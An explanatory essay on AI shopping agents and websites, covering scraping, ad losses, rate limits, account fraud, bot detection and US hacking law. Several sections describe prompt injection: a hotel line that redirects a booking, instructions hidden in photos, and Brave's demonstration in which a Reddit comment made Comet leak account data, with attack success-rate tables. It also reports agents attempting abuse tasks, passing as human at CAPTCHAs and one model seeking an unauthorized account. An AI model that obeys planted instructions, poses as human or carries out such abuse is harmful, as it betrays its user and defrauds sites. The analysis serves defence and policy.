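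For now, agents add little load on most sites. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports that an analytics company measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% of them as agents browsing for a person and 44% as bots. The count leaves out any agent that passed for human, and an agent may open more pages than other visitors. Still, the low figure is somewhat more credible because Packer sells a service that detects agents and would gain more from a high one.

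The harm from scraping doesn't depend only on volume. One user could ask an agent to copy a shop's whole catalogue for a rival. That user would be real, accountable and fully in charge of the agent, but the shop would be harmed just as it would be by a crawler.

The company behind the agents can also collect a shop's catalogue through its users' ordinary shopping. If it kept every page its agents opened, 5,000 shoppers comparing shoes might give it most of the catalogue, though none of them had asked for that. Wu's question about whose errand the agent was running covers this case in principle, but the shop can't tell whose errand it was.

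### Pages that nobody looks at

Advertising is the clearest example of how a person can be missing even when an agent has a real user. An advertiser pays a website so that people will see its advertisement. When an agent reads the page and summarizes it for its user, the user has authorized the visit but never sees the page or its advertisements.

Suppose a recipe site earns $15 for every 1,000 pages that people view. A cook who opens three recipes earns it 4.5 cents. If the cook's agent fetches 12 recipes as raw text and picks the best, the site serves four times as many pages and earns nothing. Limiting agents to small tasks would not help, since the site would earn nothing even if the agent opened only three recipes.

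Whether the publisher or the advertiser loses money depends on how the agent works. If it fetches the page's data without displaying it, no advertisement appears and the publisher loses revenue. An agentic browser on the user's own machine may display the full page while the user is away. The advertisement then counts as seen, and the advertiser may pay the publisher for it even though the user never saw it.

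A free, advertising-funded site loses something when an agent visits, even if the agent is acting for a real person. People who defend letting such agents in have to argue instead that readers never owed the site their attention, but the site has still lost something even if they are right.

Testing whether a visitor is human doesn't measure attention very well. Someone with an ad blocker passes, and so does someone who opens ten tabs and reads one. Cloudflare says a site funded by advertising needs confidence that its ads reach the end user, which requires a different check.

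Publishers also have other ways to get paid, though readers may not like them. Cloudflare expects some to leave the open web and sell their articles directly to AI companies. If others require an account for everything, offers such as three free articles a month could disappear. Publishers often enforce these per-person limits by recognizing browsers that have visited before. An agent that starts each errand on a company's computer, without its user's cookies, can look like a new reader every time.

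### Limits in place of a test of humanity

The defenders' best reply is that a site should limit what each person or account can do instead of checking whether the visitor is human. This works well for server load. Cloudflare describes a site that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200. The site has to turn some away, and knowing which come from people doesn't add capacity. A limit on each visitor slows an agent that opens 40 pages in a few seconds without slowing a person who opens eight.

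The site still has to decide what counts as one visitor. If it counts by IP address, thousands of customers whose agents run on one company's computers will share a single request limit. Cloudflare says a site can raise the limit for a shared address, for example to 100 requests a second instead of the ten an ordinary visitor gets. The site then has to guess how many people are behind the address, though credentials that carry their own limits would reduce the guesswork.

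A cap on purchases isn't enough for tickets, since every fan in the invented concert sale respected the two-ticket cap. The site also has to stop rewarding speed. Eric Goldman made a similar complaint in *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, a 2007 post on his blog. He wrote that Ticketmaster needed the law's help because it hadn't designed a ticket allocation system that people couldn't game.

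One such design would be a lottery, in which the site could accept entries for a whole day and then draw 5,000 winners at random. Each of the 50,000 fans would have a 10% chance whether an agent entered for them in the first second or they entered themselves hours later, so the site wouldn't need to check who had filled in the form.

But extra entries improve a person's odds in a lottery. If the 4,000 fans with agents each entered ten times under different names, there would be 86,000 entries for the same 5,000 places. A fan with one entry would have a 5.8% chance of winning, while a fan with ten would have about a 45% chance of winning at least once. An agent makes the extra entries almost effortless. The lottery is fair only if the site can limit each person to one entry, which Ticketmaster's checks on cards and phones allegedly failed to do.

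Job sites need to limit each person's applications across all employers, because each employer sees only one application from each person. Greenhouse has tried this with "My Dream Job", which lets a job seeker mark one opening a month as a first choice among all the companies on its platform. Royle reported that job seekers have sent nearly half a million of these applications, and that Chait says employers hire the people who send them at about five times the usual rate.

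Part of that difference must come from people choosing jobs that suit them, so capping everyone's applications wouldn't necessarily make anyone five times as likely to be hired. But the feature does give employers back the evidence of interest that mass applications destroyed. Applicants can still have an agent fill in the form, as long as each person gets only one first choice.

Greenhouse has also bought a company whose AI interviews applicants by voice, so that every applicant can have an interview. Chait argues that nobody would send thousands of applications if each one led to an interview. The interviews would restore the time commitment that the $20 tools removed, but only while applicants have to attend themselves. If their agents could attend for them, Greenhouse would need a way to tell whether a voice was human. AI interviews also put off some genuine candidates. According to Axios,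 38% told Greenhouse that they had walked away from a job because of one.

All of these limits weaken when people can easily get extra accounts. According to Meadowlands Media, the FTC alleges that Key Investment Group created or acquired more than 13,000 accounts. A site that stops testing whether customers are human at checkout may therefore need a stricter test when they open an account.

That might be a reasonable exchange for the person buying running shoes. She could pass the check herself when she joined, and her agent could then shop within her account's limits without claiming to be anybody. The check would do less to stop a broker, who can pay other people to open accounts and hand them over.

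## Whether a user's permission rules out account fraud

Account fraud should be the easiest of the four harms for defenders of agents to dismiss. Unlike a scalper, who can act under his real identity, someone who breaks into an account is by definition not its owner. If the owner has logged in and sent the agent, nobody seems to have broken in.

How far the login rules out fraud depends on what the agent is doing. It may be opening a new account, using one its user already has, or using its user's account on someone else's instructions.

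### Opening an account and using one

When an agent opens an account, the site has no earlier login to rely on, only what the agent enters in the form. Knowing that the agent acts for a real principal gives the site little assurance against fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude and improve their own models with the output. If Anthropic is right, these accounts were fraudulent even though an identifiable company wanted each one.

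Sometimes an agent tries to open an account that no person wants. Anthropic's September 2026 incident report describes its model Claude Mythos 5 encountering bot protection while trying to register an account for an attack that nobody had authorized. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of a Claude model struggling with a picture CAPTCHA.

An agent does no harm just by opening one account in the shoe shopper's real name, but a site that relies on per-account limits still has reason to want a person at sign-up.

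The delegated-human argument is strongest when the account already exists. The shopper's own agent isn't trying stolen passwords, and as long as it does what she asked, her account is in no more danger than if she were clicking herself.

A login shows only that somebody has the password, though. A thief who has bought the password can also log in and send an agent, which will have the thief's permission but not the owner's.

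Where the agent keeps the password also matters. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta says its Muse agent runs on Meta's computers and uses logins from secure storage that the AI model can't see, while Amazon says Muse captures customers' credentials. Both could be true, since Meta can store a password without showing it to the model. But a company that holds many people's logins is a more attractive target for thieves than one shopper's laptop.

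### An agent with somebody else's instructions

Prompt injection lets an attacker use an account without stealing its password. Educated Guesswork gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a hotel's cheapest room. The hotel has added a line to its page saying that the guest has changed their mind and would like a big suite. The model may treat that line as the guest's own words and book the suite.

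Rescorla doesn't think this adds much to what a dishonest hotel can already do, since such a hotel could tell a human guest that the cheap rooms had sold out. A booking site that lists many owners' properties is more exposed. Each owner supplies text and photos, so one of them could plant an instruction for the agent to choose their property, without the guest or the booking site knowing. The instruction can be invisible to people, for example as faint noise in a photo. A seller of running shoes could do the same on a marketplace such as Amazon.

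An attack can also cross from one site to another, as Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. They work for Brave, whose browser competes with Comet. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit page and asked Comet to summarize it. Hidden instructions in a comment on the page made Comet open the user's Perplexity account and email, then post what it found where the attacker could read it. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account, without the user doing anything beyond asking for the summary.

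Browsers normally prevent code on one site from reading what the user has open on another, but that protection didn't help because Comet's assistant moved between the sites with the user's own logins. Perplexity's first fix, issued two days after Brave reported the flaw, was incomplete. Brave thought a later fix had worked, then learned after publishing that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. That October the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole", partly because such attacks were easy to demonstrate.

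The delegated-human argument doesn't account for the possibility that a gate protects the user whose permission is supposed to satisfy it. Suppose a shop shows a CAPTCHA before anyone can add a new delivery address. If only the shopper can pass it, it stops a hijacked agent and gives her a chance to notice. But if her agent can pass it for her, an attacker who hijacks the agent can use it to pass the CAPTCHA too.

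### How often the attacks work

Developers have made some models much harder to hijack since Brave's demonstration. Browser attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026). The Decoder reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

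Attackers from outside the companies have had some success too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent both do something harmful and conceal it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

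An attack that usually fails on one attempt can still have a good chance of succeeding if it is repeated. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Every attempt on the same model failed in a restricted coding environment. But *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed.

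*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, is the most detailed test of browsing. The researchers collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites and put them into altered copies of the pages. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks drawn mostly from this collection. Whenever an attempt failed, other AI models studied why and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

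| Model | Success as first written | Success after rewriting | After rewriting, where the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

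The last column matters most for account fraud, because a thief needs the agent to take an action, such as placing an order, and gains little from a wrong answer. Sixty-four attempts is realistic, since an attacker can test attacks on their own copy of a public browser and plant only the version that works. But the seven models don't include the newest ones, and a finished browser may have extra filters that would stop some of these attacks.

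Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Chen and colleagues found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified the page as an attack when they asked it separately. A filter can act on such a warning, but the most accurate general-purpose model also flagged about one in seven harmless pages. An agent that opened 40 pages to compare shoes would stop five or six times because of false alarms. The researchers' own small detector flagged only 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the format.

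Researchers often found prompt injections on real websites, including fake verification requests. An agent that tries to pass every check may be easier to mislead with such a request.

### Whether a hijacked agent is worse than a faulty browser

In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon argues that criminals can exploit Comet's weaknesses to steal Amazon customers' private data, which also puts those customers' trust in Amazon at risk. Amazon made a similar objection to Muse in September 2026. The six banks that published joint principles that month also warned of scams, fraud and threats to customers' data. Banks have more reason to worry than most shops, since a customer can return unwanted shoes but may not be able to recover money transferred to a thief.

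The identification Amazon demands wouldn't reveal a hijacking, because the attacker changes what the agent does without changing whose software it is. But after Brave published its findings, a shop that knew which visits came from Comet could have asked those customers to confirm their orders, or suspended the agent until Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

Rescorla replies that a hijacked agent is no worse than an ordinary browser with a flaw that lets an attacker control it remotely. Browser makers disclose such flaws with nearly every release, and he asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix them. He adds that criminals probably have easier ways to attack Amazon's customers, such as credit card fraud.

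However, he says a good browser flaw is valuable, so a criminal probably wouldn't waste it on getting an iPad from Amazon. But prompt injection might be worth using on ordinary shoppers if it were cheap and easy.

Hijacking shoppers' agents may already be easy enough to be profitable. Suppose a dishonest seller hides an instruction in a product photo, 10,000 shoppers' agents open the page, and one in 200 obeys and buys a $60 item. The seller gets 50 extra sales, worth $3,000, for very little work. One in 200 is about the lowest success rate that Chen and colleagues measured before anyone rewrote the injections. Attacks that use an ordinary browser flaw stop working once users install the update, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder.

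The comparison with browser flaws therefore gives a fair idea of how much damage one attack can do, but it suggests too few attacks. It is still a good argument against barring agents altogether. Shops accept some risk from old browsers and weak passwords, and a marketplace can check its own sellers' photos for planted instructions.

Amazon's security argument didn't persuade the appeals court either. Judge Smith (2026) called it "weak" in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity said it had since dealt with the risks, and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, wrote that the court found Amazon's security concerns "unconvincing". That is a little stronger than the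 opinion, because Smith accepted that the expert had provided "some support" for the idea that Comet's assistant could bring security risks to Amazon. The court was deciding only whether Amazon needed protection while the lawsuit continued, so it judged the evidence Amazon had filed, not the safety of agents in general.

### What "buy the shoes" permits

Permission for a task covers the steps that the user would expect it to involve. A shopper who asks an agent to buy running shoes has agreed to let it give the shop her address, even if she didn't mention it. She probably hasn't agreed to a monthly membership that makes the shoes cheaper, and she might be alarmed to learn that the agent had searched her email for discount codes. An agent can take many other steps that she wouldn't expect. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download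 files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these abilities.

A user's login lets an agent take steps she wouldn't expect as well as those she would. In Brave's demonstration, the user had chosen Comet, logged in to the email account and asked for a summary. Comet had all the technical access it needed, but the user hadn't agreed to anything it did after reading the comment. The delegated-human argument assumes that the agent is doing what its user asked, and this has to be true of each step, not just of the visit as a whole.

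An agent can exceed its user's wishes even when no attacker has taken control of it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. A shopper who sent one of these agents would have authorized a purchase, but surely not the purchase of an obviously fake deal.

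Ticking "I am not a robot" is another step that the shopper may never have considered. She might not mind if it gets her the shoes. But an employer who sends someone out for printer paper hasn't agreed to let him pose as a wholesaler, even if the lie gets the employer a discount. Developers of agents can't assume that a request for shoes includes permission to make false statements in the user's name.

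Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers check each action against what the user asked for, and get the user's approval before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. They also want browsers to keep agents away from accounts that a task doesn't need, since summarizing a Reddit page shouldn't require access to anyone's email. A guest who was asked for approval would catch the hotel's trick if they read the price of the suite first, but not if they approved everything out of habit. Comet's rule that users must approve purchases wouldn't stop an attack like Brave's, in which the agent doesn't buy anything.

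### Who pays for the wrong order

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card, such as a thief's purchases, to $50. The Act defines unauthorized use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

An agent's honest mistake doesn't fit that definition well. If the agent orders the wrong size, the bank can say that the shopper authorized the agent to buy shoes, and she will have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the bank sides with her and reverses the payment, the shop loses the money, as the airline might for the 5pm flight to Madrid.

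A hijacked purchase is harder to classify. The attacker had no authority, but the order came from the shopper's account, through software she had chosen to trust. For debit cards and bank transfers, a US rule called Regulation E doesn't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer had given access to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule suits a customer who lends a card to a nephew who then spends too much, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent. The customer may have to bear the loss if the agent counts as a person with access, but she has a better claim to a refund if it is only a tool that the attacker misused. The appeals court treated Comet's assistant as a tool, but only for the purposes of hacking law.

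In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa announced payment systems for AI agents, called Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce. Both give the agent a token to use in place of the card number, and Visa said customers would be able to set spending limits. A $100 limit would block an order for twelve pairs of shoes at $89 each, but not an order for one pair in the wrong size. The token shows that the customer allowed the agent to pay, but there could still be a dispute over what she wanted.

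The six banks want each purchase to carry a record of instructions, which would help settle that dispute. If the record showed that the shopper had asked for a size 9 and the agent had ordered an 8, neither she nor the shop would be at fault. The agent's maker would be the obvious one to pay, but the record alone wouldn't require it to. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, the law of compensation for harm.

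Until courts or contracts settle this, it seems fairest to charge whoever could most easily have prevented the loss. The dishonest seller would be first in line for a planted photo, followed perhaps by the marketplace that displayed it or the company whose agent obeyed it. The agent's maker would usually be responsible for a wrong size, unless the shopper's request was vague. A shop that knew it was dealing with an agent and didn't ask for confirmation might fairly share the cost. If the agent had claimed to be human, the shop would have a good reason to refuse to pay.

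## Whether a site can tell an authorized agent from an abusive one

The delegated-human argument holds only if a real person asked for the errand and is entitled to it. The shop can't tell whether this is true, because it receives only requests, clicks and a card number, and a thief's agent can send the same things.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on office computers, describes authorization as "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". The study compared an agent with a program that ran the same script and connected in the same pattern, but to a different remote service. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. A shop has even less information, because a customer's agent and a thief's may use the same AI service.

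### A thousand automated visits

Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 automated sessions in a day. In 600 of them, an agent serves a real customer, and the shop earns an average of $2 from each. The other 400 are abusive, perhaps testing stolen cards, and each costs the shop $5. Admitting all of them would bring in $1,200 and lose $2,000, for a net loss of $800. If the shop can't tell the two kinds apart, it does better to block them all, including the 600 that serve real customers.

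Whether a shop should admit everyone depends on the share of sessions that are abusive. If a good session earns $2 and an abusive one costs $5, the shop breaks even when 5*a* = 2(1 − *a*), where *a* is the abusive share. This gives *a* = 2/7, or about 29%, above which admitting everyone loses money. In general, the break-even share is the value of a good session divided by the sum of that value and the cost of an abusive one.

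The shop has to choose one policy for all the sessions it can't tell apart, so the person buying running shoes can't get an exception for her agent, even though it does the shop no harm.

Blocking costs a shop less if its customers will come back without their agents. If half of the 600 customers would return and buy by hand, admitting an agent gains the shop only $1 on average, and the break-even share falls to one in six. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Meta responded to blocks on its Muse agent by saying that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away its customer. Meta's argument is probably truer of a small shop than of Amazon.

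Now suppose each customer's agent says it serves a real customer but offers no proof. If abusers make the same claim in only 200 of their sessions, a quarter of the sessions with the claim are abusive, and the shop should admit every session that makes it. But that gives abusers a reason to make the claim in their other 200 sessions too. Once they make it in more than 240, the abusive share passes 2/7 and the shop should ignore the claim. Abusers do seem to make such claims. According to the headline of a report that the security company Cequence produced with KPMG, bots trying stolen passwords masquerade as legitimate agents.

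A claim the shop can check is more useful. Suppose 500 of the 600 customers' agents carry proof, and abusers get the same proof for 20 sessions, perhaps by taking over accounts. A shop that admits only sessions with proof gains $1,000 from the customers and loses $100 to the abusers. The proof can work even if some abusers get it, as long as it is much harder for them to get than for customers.

A signature that identifies an agent's maker may not be enough for a site to tell an authorized agent from an abusive one. hCaptcha, a company that sells CAPTCHAs, reported in October 2025 that it had tested agent products on 20 common kinds of abuse, including card testing and opening multiple accounts, and that they attempted nearly everything it asked. A customer's agent and a thief's agent could therefore carry the same company's signature. A person's record as a good customer would be better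 evidence. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes tokens that a site could use to vouch for a person it already knows to other sites, while keeping that person anonymous.

The shop can also make its mistakes cheaper. If emailing customers to confirm their orders cut the average cost of an abusive session from $5 to $1, the break-even share of abusive sessions would rise to two-thirds, and the shop could admit everyone at a profit. Walmart also limits the possible damage. It lets Muse buy through Muse's own profile, with a spending limit that the customer sets, as KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* reported in November 2026.

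| What the shop does | Customers' agents admitted | Abusive sessions admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits everyone | 600 | 400 | –$800 |
| Blocks 95% of all automation | 30 | 20 | –$40 |
| Blocks everyone | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Admits everyone, but confirms orders | 600 | 400 | +$800 |
| Admits only sessions with proof | 500 | 20 | +$900 |

A detector that catches 95% of automation cuts the shop's loss to $40, but 40% of the sessions it lets through are still abusive. Even a perfect detector would only cut the loss to zero. To make money from agents, the shop needs to separate legitimate sessions from abusive ones, or reduce the cost of the abusive ones.

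### How often detectors notice an agent

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detection systems that run in the background, including Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. It tested each one on 150 automated sessions, divided equally between simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, so whether a site detects automation depends a lot on which system it uses.

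Roundtable's product, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha study visitors' behaviour as well as their devices. These three did better than the other two systems, including Cloudflare's Turnstile, which rely mainly on details of the device and its connection. But even reCAPTCHA v3 let ChatGPT Agent through on a sign-up form.

Roundtable's product came first in a test that Roundtable designed. The published rates combine all three kinds of automation, so they don't show how often each system caught AI agents. Roundtable acknowledged that it hadn't measured how often each system would wrongly flag a person, so a system that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

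hCaptcha shows a challenge when it suspects a bot, and Roundtable counted the session as caught unless the AI agent completed the challenge. Many agents refused to try, although most could easily solve the challenges when they did. So some of the agents counted as caught could have solved the challenge but declined to. Such a gate lets through agents that are willing to pass for human while stopping more scrupulous ones.

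### Puzzles test skill

Agents have become much better at CAPTCHAs since 2025. In May of that year, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of puzzle, and the best agent scored 53.3 percentage points below people.

A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70%, and Qwen-Max only 9.4%. Opus's success rate fell to 79.2% when the researchers surrounded the puzzles with irrelevant or misleading content, and to 62% on harder versions of five of them.

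For eight of the puzzles, the researchers also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with the way a visitor was meant to solve it. Many correct answers failed this check:

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and consistent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
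| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The researchers wrote these checks themselves, so the results don't show how agents would do against a commercial gate, and stronger models have come out since. But the results explain why companies that sell gates now give more weight to how a visitor solves a puzzle than to the answer.

Neither kind of check tests whether an agent is authorized. A professional thief has more reason than a shopper to pay for a strong model, so the thief's agent may pass a puzzle that the shopper's cheaper, weaker agent fails.

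Puzzles can still be worth having. hCaptcha says it regularly sees them cut total attack volume by 70% to 90%. In the invented shop, an 80% cut would reduce the abusive sessions from 400 to 80. If all 600 customers' agents still got through, the shop would make $800. If the puzzle also stopped 80% of the customers' agents, abuse would still make up 40% of the remaining sessions, and the shop would lose $160. Attacks fall by 80% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the shop would make or lose money.

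### Recognizing agents by how they behave

Many detectors sort visitors into only two groups, humans and bots, and agents don't fit well into either. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three each classified between 30% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth flagged every session as a bot, but the researchers considered it brittle because it relied on features that weren't specific to agents. When they retrained detectors with "agent" as a third group, those detectors identified every agent session.

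That perfect score probably overstates how well the method works. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did other things, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell one task from another.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people and agents the same tasks. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum, then recruited 56 students to use it and sent each of seven agents to it 1,000 times. The students typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents. They also moved the pointer continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. A classifier trained on such differences separated people from agents almost perfectly and usually identified the specific agent.

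On a task that wasn't in its training data, the detector's score fell from over 0.99, where 1 is perfect, to as low as 0.63 when it used behaviour alone. It stayed above 0.93 when it also used technical details of the browser, but this combined version needed about a minute of activity to perform best. A shop could collect that much while an agent compared shoes, but a thief who needs only one quick request might finish before then.

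These studies suggest that a determined site can recognize many of today's agents even if they don't identify themselves, but not that it can tell which ones are acting for a customer. Choudhary and colleagues found that the signal came from the automation software that produces the clicks, not from the AI's reasoning, so a thief who used the same software would produce the same signal. Neither study has separate groups for authorized and abusive agents, and it is hard to see how the researchers could have defined those groups from pointer movements.

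A site can learn more from what a visitor does. A session that tries 300 passwords is abusive whoever sent it, and the site can stop it without knowing whether it is automated. This catches crude attacks but misses abuse spread across many accounts. Each of the 49 accounts that allegedly bought 273 Taylor Swift tickets would have looked much like an ordinary fan's.

### What the 57% figure counts

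In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were making more web requests than people. The company's public tracker put the bots' share at 57.6%, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. A shop owner might see this as a reason to block bots, since it seems to suggest that most visitors are not customers.

Requests are a poor measure of visitors, however. If one person opens 15 pages by hand and another person's agent fetches 20 to answer a question, bots have made 57% of the requests, although each set of requests served one person. Sandi Besen, a researcher at IBM, says a research agent may run 20 searches for a single question. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that much of the bot traffic is search indexing and scraping that has gone on for years. She also thinks the count of human requests is too low, because Google stores copies of some pages and serves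 them to readers itself.

The count may also miss bots. Fortune (2026) pointed out that detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. Agentic browsers that look like ordinary ones may therefore be counted as people. Nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

Agents account for little of the 57%. HUMAN Security found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 and that agent traffic grew fastest, yet agents remained a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic involved shopping, media or travel, so an average for the whole web would be too low for a shoe shop and too high for a village library.

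An owner deciding whether to admit agents needs to know what share of the site's automated sessions are abusive. The 57% figure doesn't help because it combines search engines, scrapers, thieves and shoppers' assistants. A shop could estimate its own share by admitting a small random sample of sessions it would normally block and counting the sales, chargebacks and stolen accounts that follow. At 80 cents a session, a sample of 200 would cost the invented shop about $160.

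### Customers stopped by mistake

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a site gets 9,700 visits from people and 300 from agents, and its detector flags 90% of the agent visits and 2% of the human ones. It flags 270 agent visits and 194 human visits, so more than 40% of the visits it flags are human.

The classifier's mistakes probably affect some users more than others. The students in Wang and colleagues' study typed and moved a mouse in the usual way. A blind shopper who uses a keyboard and a screen reader may never move the pointer, and the study doesn't show how the classifier would label her.

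Detection software that misidentifies agents as scrapers may also inconvenience people. After some accidental blocks in October 2026, Neely warned that websites could start showing more "prove you are not a robot" screens.

A shop can stop an agent by accident even after agreeing to admit it. Managers at the two companies usually make the agreement, but a filter does the blocking, and a security supplier may run it. The filter has to recognize the agent before the agreement has any effect. Meta was signing only a few of Muse's requests at the end of October, so a filter that relied on signatures could not have told the rest from anyone else's. A shop might also welcome agents at the checkout and forget that its filter stops them on the search page.

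Defenders of agents see mistakes like these as a good reason not to treat every block as the owner's decision. When a shop that welcomes agents blocks a shopper's agent by accident, both the shopper and the shop have agreed to the visit. But just as the shop usually can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's, the agent usually can't tell an accidental block from a deliberate one. The shop could fix the agent's problem by explaining on the page why it stopped the visit and how an agent may proceed.

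### Whether silent agents give abusive ones cover

Suppose instead that 800 of the invented shop's 1,000 automated sessions serve customers and 200 are abusive. The abusive share is now 20%, below the break-even point, so the shop admits every session rather than lose the customers' agents. It gains $1,600 from those agents and loses $1,000 to the abusive sessions. If the customers' agents carried proof of authorization that the shop could check, it could admit only them and avoid the $1,000 loss.

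Agents that don't identify themselves make a gate less useful, even when each one is harmless, because they turn automation from strong evidence of abuse into weak evidence. If a shop's only automated visitors are abusive bots, it can block everything that looks automated and lose only the people it flags by mistake. Once customers send agents that look the same as those bots, every stricter setting also loses the shop sales.

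*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file stating what agents may do there. Agents willing to follow the rules would read it, and the site could concentrate its detection on those that break them. The researchers suspect that many agents would comply if they had the chance, as major search engines' crawlers mostly obey the older robots.txt file. The file would give well-meaning agents a reason to stop behaving like those that break the rules, but it wouldn't prove that an agent serves a real customer.

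An agent that doesn't disclose that it is software does less damage if it has no way to prove that it acts for a real customer. Disclosure alone would save the shop none of the $1,000, because abusers can also say they are software once saying so gets them in. The objection to silence is strongest against a large company that could sign its agent's requests and supply evidence of a real customer but chooses not to, and weak against a student whose home-made agent no shop would recognize anyway.

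Sites also influence which agents identify themselves. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent all seven agents to their website again. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, and the other six completed every task. The researchers think the controls detected Manus because it identifies itself. The same controls admitted at least four agents, including Comet, that don't sign their requests. That gives the makers of those four little reason to have their agents identify themselves.

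## Whose visit it is in law

When a site refuses an agent, the agent's user may object that the visit is her own. American courts have dealt with this conflict mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

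The CFAA doesn't specify whose authorization counts when a customer sends another person or software into her account. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the website in 2016 and for the company behind an agent in 2026. The later decision didn't overrule the earlier one.

### Facebook's refusal and its users' permission

Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it offered them a chance to win $100 for recruiting their friends. With the permission of users who had shared their logins, its software sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling the company to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and carried on.

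In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the users' permission had arguably been enough at first. But after Facebook's letter, the court found their consent "not sufficient to grant continuing authorization" (quoted in PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, 2026). A site could therefore block a company even if the site's users had given it permission.

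The judges compared Power Ventures to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. If the bank throws him out and bans him, he can't go back in just because his friend lent him the key.

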